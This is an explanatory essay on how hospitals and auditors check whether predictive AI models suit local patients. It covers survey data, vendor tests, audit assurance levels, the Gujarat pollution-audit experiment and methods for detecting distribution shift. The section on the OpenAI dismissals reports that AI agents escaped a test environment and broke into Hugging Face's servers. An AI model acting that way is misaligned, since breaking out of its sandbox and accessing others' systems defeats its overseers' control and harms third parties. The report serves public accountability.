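People often quote two figures from this survey for the share of hospitals that evaluate their predictive models for accuracy. The first comes from the 2023 answers, which Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of some 2,400 hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated them for accuracy on their own organisation's data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Only 44% had checked for bias, such as a higher rate of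 false alarms for one group of patients. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, by government researchers Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), gives the second figure, which is that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy in 2024.

The 61% and 82% figures, reported a year apart, almost certainly measure different things, so they don't show that testing rose by that much. Hospitals reported what share of their models someone had evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system", choosing from all, most, some, few, none and don't know. The 82% includes every hospital that had tested at least a few of its models. By that measure, the 2023 figure was already 80%.

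The 61% appears to count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. Chang and colleagues put that share at 63% in 2023, and their figure for bias is 44%, the same as in *Health Affairs*. The 61% should therefore be compared with the 71% of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024. For bias, the share rose from 44% to 57%. More hospitals are testing all or most of their models, but the number testing any has hardly changed.

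Even 71% may be slightly high. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey but also counted hospitals whose models weren't connected to their electronic records. Of these 1,752 hospitals, 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, and 53% monitored most or all of them after installation. Only 47% did both and also tested for bias, which is roughly what recurring local validation would require. About a third did none of the three for most of their models.

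The answers are also self-reported, and MedTech Dive notes that concern about biased algorithms may have led hospitals to overstate their testing. Another 15% of hospitals in 2024 answered "don't know" when asked about accuracy. About half of the hospitals that received the survey completed it. The researchers weighted the answers to represent all hospitals, but this can't correct for every reason a hospital might not respond.

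In answering the question, hospitals could count a test on data from anywhere in their health system, so a small hospital could answer "all models" because a large one in the same group, with quite different patients, had tested them. The answers also don't show who ran the test, how many patients it covered, or whether anyone would have switched the model off after a bad result.

### Which hospitals test least

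The differences between hospitals are larger than the change over time. Chang and colleagues reported the following shares of hospitals that had tested all or most of their predictive models for accuracy:

| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% |
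| Government-owned | 55% | 53% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% |
| Uses another records vendor | 53% | 52% |

Independent hospitals test least. Their 2024 figure is based on roughly 170 hospitals, so the drop from 44% may be due to chance, but they clearly didn't share in the increase. They also depend heavily on vendors. Among those using predictive AI, 82% had models from the company that supplies their electronic records, and only 23% had built any themselves, compared with 55% of hospitals in larger systems.

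The hospitals with the most reason to doubt a vendor's test results are often the least able to check them, which is a problem for the view that deployers should do the checking. In the *Health Affairs* study, local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, probably because building and testing a model take similar skills. Nong pointed out that hospitals with few resources tend to buy models "off the shelf", and that the designers may have had a very different patient population in mind.

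According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that, besides lacking skill, hospitals may skip testing because it costs money, they have no financial incentive, they underestimate the harm or they believe nobody requires it. Money alone doesn't guarantee good checking. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), Nong described interviews at 13 academic medical centres, which are among the best-equipped hospitals in the country. Some had a committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others one person made the decisions.

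The amount of testing required is also growing. In the 2025 survey, hospitals with any AI use reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 listed kinds of use (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Testing each one every three months would mean about 38 tests a year. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, which is harder to score than a sepsis alarm because there are many ways to write a good note.

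### Help for hospitals that can't test alone

Nong told Tradeoffs that poorer hospitals have "two bad choices". They can use tools they can't check, or avoid AI and lose any benefit it would have brought. Supporters of local testing usually reply that a hospital can keep responsibility for the test without doing all the work itself.

One way for small hospitals to get enough cases for a test is to pool them. Ten rural hospitals that each see 20 patients a year with some disease have 200 between them, enough for a much better estimate of a model's accuracy. But pooling can hide the differences a local test is supposed to find. If a model is right for 85% of patients at nine hospitals of equal size and 50% at the tenth, the pooled figure is 81.5%, which may reassure the tenth hospital. Pooling works best among hospitals with similar patients and equipment, and each should still check its own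 results, however rough, for signs that the model performs differently there.

Hospitals can also share staff. Nong takes as a model the regional extension centres, which helped hospitals and doctors' practices with few resources to adopt electronic health records. A similar centre for AI could employ a few statisticians to run tests for dozens of hospitals, using each hospital's own patients. This seems more promising than pooling alone, because it gives hospitals the statistical skill they lack and keeps each hospital's results separate. The centre would need steady funding, since the tests have to be repeated.

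The cheapest way for a hospital to secure independent testing is through its contract with the vendor. Before paying, it can ask for a silent trial on its own patients and for the vendor's results by patient group. It can also ask for permission to share its findings with other hospitals and for notice before the vendor changes the model, because an update can make earlier tests irrelevant. But a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get these terms.

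To test a model on its own cases, a deployer needs access to them, and small banks' experience with their main software suppliers is discouraging. The OCC has asked community banks about restrictive contracts, nondisclosure agreements and limited access to the banks' own data, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*. A bank that needs its supplier's permission to extract its loan records may be unable to run the test. Buying as a group would help, as would a regulator's list of terms to ask for, which is roughly what SR 11-7 gave banks.

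### When the vendor supplies the test

The vendor can also provide the testing software. In 2024 Epic, the leading supplier of electronic health records in the United States, released seismometer, a free, open-source package that hospitals can use to evaluate models on their own data. Tools like this could help a hospital that has the data but no one to write the analysis. They also give the vendor some influence over how its own models are tested.

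A vendor can influence test results through choices that look like technical details. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis and a model flags 70 of them, but 30 of the flags arrive after doctors have started treatment. The model's sensitivity is 70% if every flag counts, but 40% if only flags raised before treatment count. Software could reasonably report either figure, and a hospital that accepts the default setting lets the vendor decide which. The vendor may also have chosen the definition of sepsis, the patients to exclude and the alarm threshold. Such choices can make the model look better than it is even if no one cheats, because the people who wrote the test may share the assumptions of the people who built the model.

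In the hospital survey, local evaluation includes tests done with the vendor's tool and tests the vendor ran on the hospital's data. The 71% figure therefore doesn't show how many hospitals decided for themselves how to test.

A hospital can partly protect itself by writing down what counts as a useful alarm before it sees any results, and by asking its own doctors to review a sample of cases by hand. It can also test the tool, for example by randomly shuffling the model's scores among patients, which should bring the AUROC close to 0.5. Shuffling would expose some software errors, but not a definition of success that makes the model look better than it is. To spot that, the hospital needs someone who knows how it treats sepsis and is willing to read the settings.

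## The case for an independent auditor, and who pays for one

Even after a local test, the hospital and the vendor haven't seen each other's data. A third-party auditor could sign confidentiality agreements with both, examine the vendor's data and the hospital's patient records, and publish only its conclusion.

### What an auditor could see

The vendor reported 90% accuracy for patients without pacemakers and 60% for patients with them, so the heart clinic, where 40% of patients have pacemakers, expected 78%. Suppose the 60% is an average of two equally sized groups, 70% for pacemaker patients under 75 and 50% for older ones, and all the clinic's pacemaker patients are over 75. The clinic's actual accuracy will then be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. The vendor couldn't have known which of many possible breakdowns this clinic would need. An auditor with both the vendor's and the clinic's records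 could calculate the clinic's accuracy and release only that number.

An auditor also makes it harder for a vendor to hide a bad result by saying "We haven't tested that", because the auditor can check the test logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It recommends that auditors assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors already do this.

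Other industries already handle the risk to trade secrets that AdvaMed raised. Before a merger, for example, companies often appoint a "clean team" that sees the other side's secrets but stays out of decisions where it could exploit them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors work under similar rules, on the company's premises or on monitored laptops. They also want computing environments in which the auditor can't copy the model and the company can't see the test questions, since it could train the model on them. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

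Even with confidential access, an auditor needs the hospital's outcome data to detect concept shift, and it has to repeat the comparison of patients at each hospital.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues mainly want auditors to verify companies' claims about safety and security, including the risk that a model performs unreliably. Their audits would therefore cover the vendor's side of the problem and leave each deployer to judge its own fit. They define four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor still has to take on trust:

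| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
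| AAL-3, high | Years; all models, training data, records and relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Very little, such as that nobody has found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

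The later dates depended on significant investment beginning soon. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all test AI companies' models, are among the authors. These organisations would get more work if companies adopted the proposal, which is a reason for some caution about its estimates.

The blood-test start-up that used university students as its healthy comparison group shows the difference between the two lower levels. An AAL-1 auditor would run its own tests for a few weeks and largely accept the company's description of its data, so it might never learn about the students. An AAL-2 auditor would look at a sample of the training data and probably notice the students' ages. It would also check that customers were getting the model it had examined, and repeat some of the company's tests, which could reveal that the company had reported only its best results. But a company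 determined to cheat could still hide bad results somewhere the auditor didn't sample.

That is much harder at AAL-3, because the auditor can examine any record it chooses. AAL-4 is for parties that expect cheating, such as two governments verifying an agreement on AI. The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Higher levels might cost several million dollars a year. If audits of medical models cost as much, a vendor with 1,000 hospital customers could pay for an AAL-1 audit by charging each one $300 to $600, while a vendor with ten would have to charge each one $30,000 to $60,000.

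### Findings that expire

An audit describes a model at one point in time, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse when its assumptions stop holding. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers reach it, and define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certificate would be downgraded or flagged until someone reviewed it. Auditors would review things that are slow to change, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year, and use automated monitoring for things that can change overnight.

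This rule suits distribution shift well, because the conditions could include the kinds of cases the deployer sees. A certificate for the Disease X device might be valid only while a clinic uses the four compatible machines and between 15% and 25% of its patients have the disease. It would lapse if the clinic began using a different machine or screening healthy people.

It is hard to decide how big a change has to be before a certificate lapses. If the limits are too tight, certificates will lapse all the time and people will ignore the warnings, but the rule does nothing if they are too loose. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have no agreed threshold comparable to those in financial auditing.

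### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The main objection is that an auditor will try to please the vendor that chooses and pays it, because an auditor that reports bad news may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. The best evidence on how much this matters, and whether anything can be done about it, comes from factories in India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

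Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
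- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factories.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end, the engineers also took unannounced readings at some of the factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for particles in the smoke as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

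The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. It also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories. Those factories presumably expected the regulator to learn the truth and act on it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, the firm reported higher pollution under the new rules. The same auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed, so the new system did not simply attract more honest ones.

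The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Duflo and colleagues think the parts support one another. A factory could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors chosen by factories would still win business by being lenient, even with repeat readings. Other evidence from the study suggests that the accuracy bonus helped too, but the researchers didn't randomise it.

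Gujarat also had two advantages that AI auditing mostly lacks. Each pollutant had a legal limit, so an auditor's report was clearly right or wrong. Nobody has set a similar limit on how far a hospital's patients may differ from those in the vendor's data. The Gujarat regulator also punished violations, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the factories. Without similar enforcement, an honest AI audit will change less.

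### Mortgage ratings and breast implants

Credit rating agencies are the best-known example of auditors paid by the firms they assess. Investors paid for ratings until about 1970, after which the agencies increasingly charged the firms issuing the bonds. By the 2000s, a bank selling securities backed by home loans could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by the US Congress, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

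Conflicts of interest explain only part of this. The agencies' models were also out of distribution, since they relied heavily on data from years when house prices were rising across the country. Even an honest agency could have been badly wrong.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help separate bias from error. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of *collateralised debt obligations*, securities built from pools of other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared how an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors rated the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business to lose. These findings suggest that payment influenced ratings,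 although the second study covered companies rather than mortgage securities.

Europe's system for certifying medical devices has a similar arrangement. Manufacturers choose and pay a notified body, which is usually a private firm. In 1997 the German firm TÜV Rheinland began certifying the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made breast implants. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder later told police that staff had hidden the evidence from the inspectors. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased. By then, about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

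TÜV said that PIP had deceived it. A patient who sued TÜV argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was using the wrong gel. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies did not have to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong.

The PIP case is stronger evidence that certifiers need access than that certifiers paid by manufacturers are too friendly to them, though people often cite it as proof of the latter. TÜV took it on trust that the company wasn't deceiving it, as an auditor would at AAL-1 and AAL-2. An inspector paid by the government could have made the same mistake if it had announced its visits and never looked at the invoices. The EU's 2017 device regulation requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, but manufacturers still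 choose and pay them.

### Why an honest certifier might reveal very little

Even a certifier that never lies can be of little use to buyers. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) shows this in a model where a single certifier sets a fee and announces in advance how much it will reveal.

Suppose vendors' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each vendor knows its own score, and hospitals pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If a certifier charges f points to publish a vendor's exact score, vendors scoring below 2f won't buy a certificate, for the same reason that low scorers stayed silent in the earlier example, where publishing had a cost. The certifier earns the most by charging 25 points. Half of the vendors then pay, so it collects an average of 12.5 points per vendor.

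Now suppose the certifier gives every vendor that pays the same certificate, with no score on it. If hospitals assume that a vendor without a certificate is worthless, every vendor will buy one. The vendors' average quality is 50, so hospitals pay each of them 50, and the certifier can charge almost all of that. It earns four times as much as before, but hospitals learn nothing about which vendors are better, because every vendor has the same certificate.

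If some products are harmful, the certifier does better by rejecting them. Its certificate then shows that a product isn't harmful, but not how good it is. A hospital should therefore ask what a vendor had to do to earn a badge such as "independently validated", and what the auditor would have published if the result had been mediocre.

In Lizzeri's model, competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, but the model assumes that they always keep to the rules they announce. Rating agencies also competed, and banks could shop for the most favourable rating. Competition helps only if certifiers can't quietly lower their standards to win a client.

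### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

Assigning auditors at random prevents this kind of shopping. In 2010 the US Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's plan to have a board assign rating agencies to some securities. The final law required only a study, and the regulator never adopted the plan. For AI the main obstacle is the shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. An auditor drawn at random might know a lot about deception by chatbots and nothing about biology, so each draw would have to be limited to auditors with the right skills.

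Vendors could also pay into a common fund, perhaps through an industry levy, from which auditors receive the same fee whatever they find. A flat fee gives an auditor no reason to favour the vendor, but it doesn't reward hard work, so repeat checks matter. If a second team rechecks a random 20% of findings and always recognises a false one, an auditor who falsifies ten findings has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of going undetected. AI is easier to recheck than smoke in one respect, because a second team can run the same tests on exactly the same model if the vendor has kept a copy. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal.

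Insurers could pay instead. An insurer that underestimates a model's risks loses money, so it wants an accurate audit. But it cares mainly about losses it has to cover, and those may not include the time nurses waste on false alarms.

Governments can pay for audits directly, as they do when supervisors review banks' models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Public funding means the auditor does not depend on the vendor for money, although a government that wants to attract AI companies may be reluctant to embarrass them.

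Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence on which works best. At AAL-3, though, they would require the money to come from someone other than the company being audited. For lower levels, they suggest that auditors avoid depending on any one client. Some professions consider a firm's independence in doubt once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. Staying below that would be hard in a field with so few companies to audit, since an auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each.

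The Gujarat experiment supports combining several of these measures. Pooling the fees while letting vendors choose their auditors would leave the most obvious problem, which is that vendors can pick lenient auditors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A vendor can also influence an auditor without paying it. Evaluators of frontier models mostly work with the companies' consent, so they may lose access to the next model if they write a harsh report. They also rely on the companies' employees to tell them which records exist and what those records mean. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned employees who had done this kind of work.

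In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

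Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had been developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported opening a sensitive message by accident. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

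OpenAI described the dismissals differently. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

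The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling confidential information, and an auditing system that depends on secrecy needs employees to follow confidentiality rules. But the dismissals could affect auditors even if Korbak's account is wrong. Employees who believe that speaking frankly with an evaluator could get them fired will say less, and the evaluator may never know what it missed. Written rules on what employees may share would help both sides. The letter asked for such rules, and Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels through which staff can report concerns.

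The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict auditors' access. OpenAI didn't end that work, and in November it announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, for conflicts of interest and for publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months.

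OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet the promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that no one forced OpenAI to invite them. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it can at least tell readers if OpenAI keeps something from it.

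## Whether fit can be judged without the training data

Auditors ask for a vendor's training data to find out whether a model suits the people who will use it. A hospital can ask this in two ways, and only one involves the training data.

A buyer can ask whether its cases are like the training cases, or whether the model works on its cases. The first question requires comparing the buyer's population, Q, with the vendor's population, P, so somebody needs a sample of P or a good summary of it. The second requires only some of the buyer's own cases with known outcomes. The buyer can run the model on them and count the errors without knowing what the vendor trained on.

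The second question is the one that matters to patients. Inferring its answer from the answer to the first is safe only under assumptions that can't be confirmed from the inputs. The inference is tempting because inputs arrive every day, while outcomes take time and money to collect.

### Testing for a shift

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly have come from the same population. Suppose a vendor shares the ages of four of its patients (41, 48, 52 and 55), and a clinic's first four patients are 63, 67, 70 and 78. The clinic's patients are 20.5 years older on average.

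To see whether chance could explain the gap, the clinic splits the eight ages into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. Only two splits produce a gap of 20.5 years: the real one and the same split with the groups swapped. If both groups came from the same population, a gap this large would occur about 3% of the time (2 in 70). This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the clinic concludes that the ages differ.

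Real cases have many inputs, so analysts often train a second model to distinguish the vendor's cases from the clinic's. If the populations are the same, this model can do no better than chance. On 1,000 cases not used to train it, half from each source, chance would give about 500 correct answers and seldom more than 531. Getting 560 right would be strong evidence of a shift, and the inputs the second model relies on can suggest what has changed.

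Both versions need the vendor's cases, because they involve shuffling cases and telling the two sets apart. A published summary is only a partial substitute. Suppose half of the vendor's patients are men and half are over 65, and the same is true at the clinic. In the vendor's data, all the men are over 65 and all the women are younger, while at the clinic all the women are over 65 and all the men are younger. The summaries match, but the vendor never tested the model on anyone with the same combination of age and sex as the clinic's patients.

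The clinic could send its inputs to the vendor for testing, but then the vendor chooses which inputs to compare and the threshold for concern. A better option for many deployers is to build their own reference sample. A hospital that has tested a model locally can keep those cases and compare later patients with them. The comparison shows whether its patients have changed since the hospital last knew the model worked, which is what it needs to know to decide when to test again. It doesn't show whether they resemble the patients in the training data.

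### Harmless shifts and hidden ones

A shift test can show that two populations differ, but not whether the model does worse on one of them. In the pacemaker example, the model is 90% accurate for patients without a pacemaker and 60% accurate for patients with one. Of the vendor's patients, 20% had a pacemaker, so overall accuracy was 84%. At a clinic where only 5% have one, a large enough test would detect a clear shift, but the model's accuracy would be higher, at 88.5%.

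The result also depends on how much data the tester has. Suppose the clinic's patients are half a year older on average, and ages have a standard deviation of 15 years. With 10,000 patients on each side, the test would probably flag this trivial difference. With 200 on each side, it would usually miss even a two-year difference. A hospital that treats every flagged shift as a failure will therefore raise more alarms as its records grow, even if its patients don't change.

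Comparing inputs cannot reveal concept shift, in which the link between inputs and outcome changes while the inputs stay the same. *Explanation Shift* (2023) points out that monitoring the model's predictions as well doesn't help, since identical inputs produce identical predictions.

This problem is probably worse for banks' lending models and hospitals' record-based models than for models that read images. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the link between inputs and outcomes are common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders, whereas people label pictures fairly consistently. For example, a loan application might not record whether the applicant's employer is about to close. If more employers in a town are in trouble, the same application carries a higher risk, but the bank's inputs look the same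 as before.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a model's accuracy on Q can't in general be worked out from complete knowledge of P and of the inputs in Q. Without further assumptions about the model, it can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one possible relationship between inputs and outcomes in Q.

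A small example shows why. Take the test from the two-hospital example, with its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. At the first hospital, where 10% of patients were ill, 47% of its alarms were true. Suppose a new hospital gets 310 alarms per 1,000 patients and doesn't yet know any outcomes. There are at least two explanations:

| What changed | True alarms, of 310 | Missed patients, of 690 | Accuracy |
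|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is more common (label shift) | 240 | 60 | 87% |
| More patients have the signs that trigger an alarm, and the signs mean what they did before (covariate shift) | 146 | 17 | 82% |

In the first row, 30% of patients are ill, and the test catches 80% of them. In the second, 47% of alarms are true, as at the first hospital. The hospital's inputs are the same in both rows, so any method that uses only inputs must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one. Garg and colleagues give a version of this example with continuous inputs. If there is no limit on how the link can change, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

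Either explanation would be enough if the hospital knew which one was true. Under label shift it can work out the new prevalence from the number of alarms, as in the first row. Under covariate shift it can reweight the vendor's results to match its own mix of patients, provided the vendor tested some patients of every kind the hospital sees. The earlier calculation by patient group is a simple version of this. Either way, the hospital has to justify its assumption with knowledge of the disease, because the inputs can't justify it.

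Training a new model for the hospital without its outcomes is just as hard. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make it possible:

- The inputs in the two populations are similar.
- Some single model, of the kind being trained, works well on both.
- The link between inputs and outcome is the same in both.

Ben David and colleagues proved that the third assumption isn't enough when combined with only one of the others. An unchanged link helps little if, for example, all the hospital's patients are over 80 and the vendor had none that old. The researchers also found pairs of problems that look identical from the available data, even though reweighting the training cases helps greatly in one and does serious damage in the other.

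Another way to see the difficulty is through a standard bound on a model's error, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out:

error on Q ≤ error on P + discrepancy + λ

The *discrepancy* measures how much more the model can disagree with rival models on the new inputs than on the old ones, and an analyst can estimate it without outcomes. The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest total error that any single rival model makes on the two populations together, and estimating it generally requires outcomes from Q. In the textbook case where the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight, the error on P and the discrepancy are both zero. But every rule that is right about a picture before the swap is wrong about it afterwards, so λ and the model's error on Q are both 100%. Stavropoulos shows that a suitable training method can remove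 the first term from the bound, but not λ.

Despite these results, estimates from inputs can still be useful. Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method that uses the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right for 84% of the vendor's test cases. The vendor finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 84% of those cases, say 0.7. If the model's confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 75% of the hospital's cases, the method estimates its accuracy there at 75%. In their experiments, mostly with images, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The vendor could publish the cutoff without giving away any data.

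The method in *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) fits the split between vendor and deployer even more closely. The vendor uses labelled cases to learn how signals such as the model's confidence relate to whether its predictions are correct. The deployer supplies only unlabelled inputs. The filter then estimates accuracy on both sides. It outputs "suitable" if there is enough statistical confidence that the deployer's accuracy is no more than a chosen margin below the vendor's, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With a vendor accuracy of 90% and a margin of 5 points, a deployer estimate of 88% ± 2 points would pass, but 87% ± 3 points would not, because the range extends below 85%.

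On a benchmark of satellite photographs from different years and regions, the filter detected every fall in accuracy of more than 3 percentage points. But it relies on confidence signals relating to accuracy at the hospital in the same way as they did in the vendor's data, and a model can be confidently wrong about a kind of patient absent from its training data. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this relationship will hold without assumptions about how the populations differ.

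More recent work hasn't removed this limit. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes existing methods as mainly rules of thumb that get less reliable under shift, because all their evidence comes from the model being judged. It adds a general-purpose model as a second source of evidence. This may help when the two models make different mistakes, but the added model can't detect a change in the outcomes either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies models that output a set of possible answers, similarly concludes that when the shift is unrestricted, unlabelled inputs can describe it but can't certify performance, while a sample with known outcomes can.

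### Accepting with a guarantee or declining

Even if no algorithm can guarantee accuracy on every new population, one might be able to identify the populations for which it can give a guarantee. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) makes this idea precise. The algorithm receives labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q. It either accepts and returns a model whose error on Q is below a stated limit, or it rejects. It must accept, with high probability, when the inputs in the two populations have the same distribution, so it can't meet the definition by always rejecting.

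Suppose people have a disease exactly when their level of some blood protein is above a fixed cutoff. In the training data, everyone below 48 is well and everyone above 52 is ill. The cutoff must be between 48 and 52, so only patients in that range have an uncertain diagnosis. If at most 1% of the hospital's patients are in it, the algorithm can accept and guarantee an error of about 1% or less, even if the hospital's patients are otherwise nothing like the vendor's. If 30% are in it, the algorithm declines. The guarantee assumes that the same cutoff applies at the hospital, which is not true under concept shift.

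The uncertain region is harder to describe when there are many inputs, so the researchers also use a second approach. The algorithm compares the two populations' averages for each input, then for products of two inputs, three inputs and so on. If these averages match closely enough, then for certain kinds of model, good performance on P carries over to Q. But the number of averages grows quickly as larger products are included. With 100 inputs, there are about 5,000 averages for products of up to two inputs and about 4.6 million for products of up to four.

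The guarantee is a real advance on a shift test, because accepting means something about accuracy. Several limits still keep it away from hospital purchasing:

- It covers simple kinds of model, such as decision trees and *halfspaces*, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cutoff, much like a credit scorecard. The algorithm trains its own model and doesn't certify one that a vendor has already built.
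- It assumes that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that efficient algorithms need some such assumption even for halfspaces, if certain long-studied computing problems are as hard as experts believe.
- When no rule fits both populations perfectly, the guarantee weakens in proportion to λ, which the hospital can't measure without outcomes.
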